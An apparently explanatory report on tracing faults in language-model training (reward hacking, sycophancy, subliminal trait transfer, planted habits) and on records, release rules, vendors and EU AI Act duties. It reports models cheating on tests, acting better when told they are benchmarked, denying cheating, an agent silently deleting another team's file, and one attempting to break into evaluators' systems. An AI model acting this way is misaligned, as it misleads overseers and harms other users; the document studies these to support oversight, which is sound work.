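|---|---|---|
| Original style reward | 40 | 30 |
| Repaired style reward | 15 | 2 |

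In this case the reward is the larger cause, but fixing it alone would leave more than a third of the mentions. OpenAI removed both the reward and the data, and its account doesn't include a retraining comparison of this kind. Its explanation is convincing, but how much each cause contributed is unknown.

A developer can save computation by restarting from the checkpoint before the suspect stage, but comparing the original and repaired training still requires several random seeds. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a habit in a small model by giving extra reward to rollouts that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". In three runs with identical settings, the trained model used the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A fall from 70% to 40% between one original run and one repaired run could therefore be chance.

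In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rollouts that had received the bonus. The habit fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect, which is strong evidence that the bonus mattered.

Some methods use less compute by estimating each example's influence from its gradient, the change it makes to the model's weights. Nautiyal found them unreliable for reinforcement learning. Ranking training steps by the size of the gradient, without any information about the unwanted behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. Results for individual rollouts also changed between seeds and between batches of responses from the same model. These estimates can suggest what to remove in a retraining test, but they can't replace the test.

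### When searching the data works

Developers can trace some faults to specific training examples. *Where do LLM values come from* cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Goodfire, an interpretability company, deliberately added references to goblins to preference data, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the company's method identified the problem and removed its effects.

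Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a fault that nobody had planted. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between the new responses and the old refusals, then looked for comparisons in which the preferred and rejected responses differed in the same way. They retrained the model after each of three changes:

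| Change to the 378,000 comparisons | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspicious | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove every comparison involving the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

In many of the top-ranked comparisons, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels on these comparisons is a direct fix, although it slightly lowered the model's mathematics score.

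Broader habits are harder to remove by filtering the training data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied a scaled-down version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for the model saying "your feelings are valid" didn't make it say so any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings". Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data didn't make the model use less bold text either. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusal.

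The search methods did have some use. When Rosser and Lee mixed harmful financial advice into ordinary data, an AI judge found 97% of it, and removing what it flagged eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. They suspect that the model had picked up most of the other habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits.

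### Faults that pass from one model to the next

A model can also learn a fault from data in which no single example shows it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when the user objected. DPO on comparisons with no overt examples of this behaviour raised the rate from 12% to 32%.

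The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the comparisons, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these comparisons alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Removing 60,000 suspicious comparisons from the full dataset had little effect, because the difference in sycophancy was spread across all of the comparisons. Blank and colleagues recommend using similarly sycophantic models to write the preferred and rejected responses.

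Subliminal learning is the hidden transfer of traits through unrelated data. In the original 2025 experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had the teacher paraphrase ordinary text, and the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so reading or filtering the text wouldn't have prevented it.

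Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved its own counting accuracy from about 27% to 60%. A student built on a different base model didn't improve.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student models have to be related for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concluded that the two models don't need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Training on outputs from another model family may therefore reduce the risk without removing it. The risk is more of a concern for a developer who trains each model on its predecessor's outputs.

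An AI labeler's scores can also pass a trait to the policy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored each response with two judges that had different hidden traits, and separated the part of the reward they shared from the part on which they differed. The part on which they differed made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the transfer in both settings tested. Since the trait came through the scores, checking the policy's rollouts for suspicious text would not have been enough.

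### Records to keep

An investigation like OpenAI's depends on records that the developer made before anyone suspected a problem:

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The model, version and system prompt behind every generated example | To find or remove everything that a faulty model wrote |
| The version of every reward model, rubric and AI labeler prompt, with the dates of use | To match a change in behavior to a change in the reward |
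| The score from each reward signal, before adding them up | To find which signal favored the feature |
| The full text of rollouts | To compare matched outputs and search for features nobody had thought of |
| Checkpoints and training settings for each stage | To retrain from just before the suspected cause |
| A list of the later datasets that reuse each output | To find which other models may have learned the fault |

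Missing records have already limited research. Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate the average sycophancy of the models used to build Tülu 3's dataset, which is also open, because it doesn't specify which model wrote each response. Nautiyal had to generate new responses to analyse individual rollouts, because the training logs stored hashes (short codes computed from the text) instead of the text itself. By contrast, Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, publishes its preferred and rejected responses, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. Goodfire used these to trace a loss of safety in OLMo 3 to individual comparisons.

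In the lighthouse example, a developer who logged only total reward would see that lighthouse rollouts scored half a point higher, but couldn't tell whether to repair the style reward or the correctness reward. The list of reused outputs matters most when another model is already in training, as GPT-5.5 was. The team could use it to find which of that model's datasets contain the affected outputs, and whether there is still time to filter them before the next stage.

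## Deciding when to stop training or withhold a release

A check protects users only if someone acts on a bad result. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI gives its own account of the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### The GPT-4o update

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

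Changes that are acceptable individually can add up to a problem. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and three new signals each favor the flattering answer by 0.4. Adding any one signal leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, but adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would then favor the flattering answer by an extra factor of about 7.4.

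OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't prevent the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of each change alone | Each looked beneficial | They couldn't show the combined effect |
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of the testing, and OpenAI gave the other results more weight |
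| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | The metrics weren't detailed enough to show sycophancy |

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the metrics in such tests and the update had just trained the model to earn them. It should do well on that metric whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI also looks at side-by-side preferences and usage, but people who enjoy flattery may raise those figures too.

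Only the testers' doubts correctly indicated a problem, and OpenAI had no rule for handling them. It had to choose between favorable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it relied on the numbers. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

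It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, try an "alpha" phase with volunteers, and publish known limitations with each update.

The goblin investigation offers some evidence of how OpenAI has handled such impressions since. When one researcher noticed odd words, the team counted them, and the GPT-4o testers' doubts needed the same kind of follow-up. But the team didn't find the cause until a later model was using the words more often. A threshold agreed in advance could have started that search earlier.

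### What to settle before a run

Each reward signal needs a named owner who reads examples of responses it scores highly and can switch it off. For example, the owner of a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings would have to show that it doesn't favor agreement over accuracy.

The developer also has to define which changes require a new review. A reasonable list includes a new reward signal, a different weight on an existing signal, a new reward model or AI labeler, and a new source of fine-tuning data. The review should cover the combined model, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations. Training once with all ten changes and once with each change left out takes 11 runs. In the invented example, removing any one of the three signals would put the honest answer ahead again, so the developer would learn that their combined weight was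 the problem.

Before anyone sees the reward curve, the team should write down which results will pause training, including any statistical stopping rule. Idle hardware is expensive, so the investigation that follows each pause needs a deadline. Anyone who can overrule a pause shouldn't be responsible for the launch date, and should have to record the reason and evidence for overruling it.

A majority vote is a poor way to decide whether to act on testers' doubts. Suppose five testers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a real problem. At least one will notice it 83% of the time, but a majority will do so only 16% of the time. Giving every tester a veto would block many good releases, though, because if each also has a 5% chance of raising an unfounded concern, at least one will do so in 23% of reviews.

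A better rule is that if even one tester raises a concern about a behavior, the team must measure it before release. The measurement can be quick. If the old version endorses a user's bad plan in 10% of conversations and the new one in 20%, about 200 conversations with each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester should help write the prompts, because a colleague who doesn't share the concern may test the wrong thing.

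These triggers are illustrative, and a developer would need to set its own thresholds:

| Trigger | Action | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| A new reward signal, or a weight changed by more than 10% | Repeat the behavior tests on the combined model | Nobody |
| Reviewers confirm hacks in more than 1% of rollouts on one task | Remove the task from training and repair its grader | Head of safety, in writing |
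| People clearly prefer an earlier checkpoint | Pause the run and read the responses that gained most reward | Head of safety, in writing |
| One tester reports an unwanted behavior | Measure it in 200 conversations with each version | Nobody |
| The new version shows the behavior clearly more often | Withhold the release until the team finds the cause | Chief executive, after hearing the tester |
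| Complaints about one behavior double after release | Restore the previous version, then investigate | Head of safety, in writing |

The last action is only possible if the developer keeps the previous version ready to run.

### Labeling vendors

Many developers buy comparisons from vendors, whose contracts and pay affect how labelers work. Suppose a vendor pays labelers $1.25 per comparison and expects each one to take five minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A labeler who spends eight minutes checking the claims earns $9.38 an hour, while one who skims both responses in three minutes earns $25. A bonus for agreeing with other labelers rewards people for guessing what their colleagues will choose, so someone who spots an error the others missed may lose money by reporting it.

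For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control over their work.

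Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. This gives workers a reason to accept a comparison they can't judge, since declining it may mean more unpaid waiting. Paying for skipped items would remove that incentive.

The survey covered many kinds of data work, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's questions. It also didn't measure label errors. A developer can measure them by giving the same gold tasks to labelers with and without the vendor's time limit and comparing their accuracy.

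Some checks hardly depend on the vendor. If the developer runs the labeling software, it has the timestamps and can insert gold tasks that the vendor doesn't know about. It can also send some of the same pairs to two vendors. For other information it needs rights in the contract:

- each labeler's separate answers under a stable pseudonym, before the vendor filters or merges them
- the instructions and training that labelers actually received, including any tips the vendor added
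- pay rates, time targets and the scores that can cost someone their work
- the same access to subcontractors, because data workers often sit several contracts away from the developer

Labelers will know about problems that these records miss, but they may not report them to the company that decides whether they get more work. Some contractors have lost their jobs over suspected AI use. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also describe restrictive non-disclosure agreements. A developer could offer a confidential way to report unclear instructions and require the vendor to exempt these reports from its non-disclosure agreements.

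### What developers disclose

Developers describe the safety testing of major releases in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models and "blocker deception", as well as many on biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that many items in system cards have to be there in case something goes wrong but look exactly as one would expect.

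Some of the most useful disclosures of 2026 about faulty rewards and monitors came in separate posts, such as OpenAI's account of the goblins and Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents.

An outsider judging a developer's training checks would need to know how often the policy hacked during training and on which tasks, what share of the hacks the monitors caught, and whether the flagged rollouts stayed in the training data. A developer could publish these figures without describing the loopholes. Outside testers can measure the finished model's cheating rate, but that rate doesn't replace the figures from training.

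### Outside tests of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models. The benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

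| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain the smaller ones. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a serious weakness, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

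The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden code without leaving the permitted scope. All five models tested cheated at least some of the time (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026). An AI monitor read each transcript, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model attempting it set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

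AISI also asked the models about their conduct. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating didn't clearly increase or decrease with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods substantially affect cheating.

A model that rarely cheats doesn't prove that its developer has good training checks, because the training tasks may have offered few chances to cheat. If one developer's tasks contained no loopholes, its monitor would have nothing to catch, yet its model might cheat less than that of a developer whose tasks were full of loopholes and whose monitor prevented 90% of the hacking. To find out what a monitor contributed, a developer would have to compare the model with one trained without it.

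The exploit rate also depends on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes that made the test environments harder to exploit, with no change to the models' training, lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms. This implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

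A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results very tentative. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's benchmark.

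A high rate of cheating is stronger evidence that quality control failed. If a finished model cheats in half of its runs on ordinary tasks, the developer's checks either missed the behavior or didn't lead to an effective fix. But the rate doesn't show which check failed, or whether someone saw the warning and released the model anyway.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has one rule on feedback loops and another on documenting training, and they apply from different dates.

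Article 15 of the EU AI Act includes a rule on feedback loops for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. Training a chatbot on user ratings doesn't by itself make it high-risk. The article also doesn't specify whether a system "continues to learn" if its weights stay fixed until the developer releases a retrained version.

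The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty. It now applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. There are several exceptions:

- For products in Section B of Annex I, which now include machinery, Article 15 doesn't apply directly.
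- For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the European Commission may limit the requirement where product law already gives equal or better protection.
- Systems already on the market when the duty begins are covered only if their design changes significantly from then on. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep an up-to-date technical record of the training and testing process and the evaluation results. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents, which include training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, the EU AI Act's category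 for the most advanced models. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), explains that models in that category must also meet the requirements in Section 2 of Annex XI.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, and the 2026 amendment didn't postpone them. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

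A provider that added a thumbs-up reward today would therefore probably have to record it, since the reward is part of what the model is trained to optimize. But the provider has to show this technical record only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only when they ask. The Act's separate public summary covers the content used for training, and Annex XI doesn't specifically require a reward-hacking rate or a monitor's recall.
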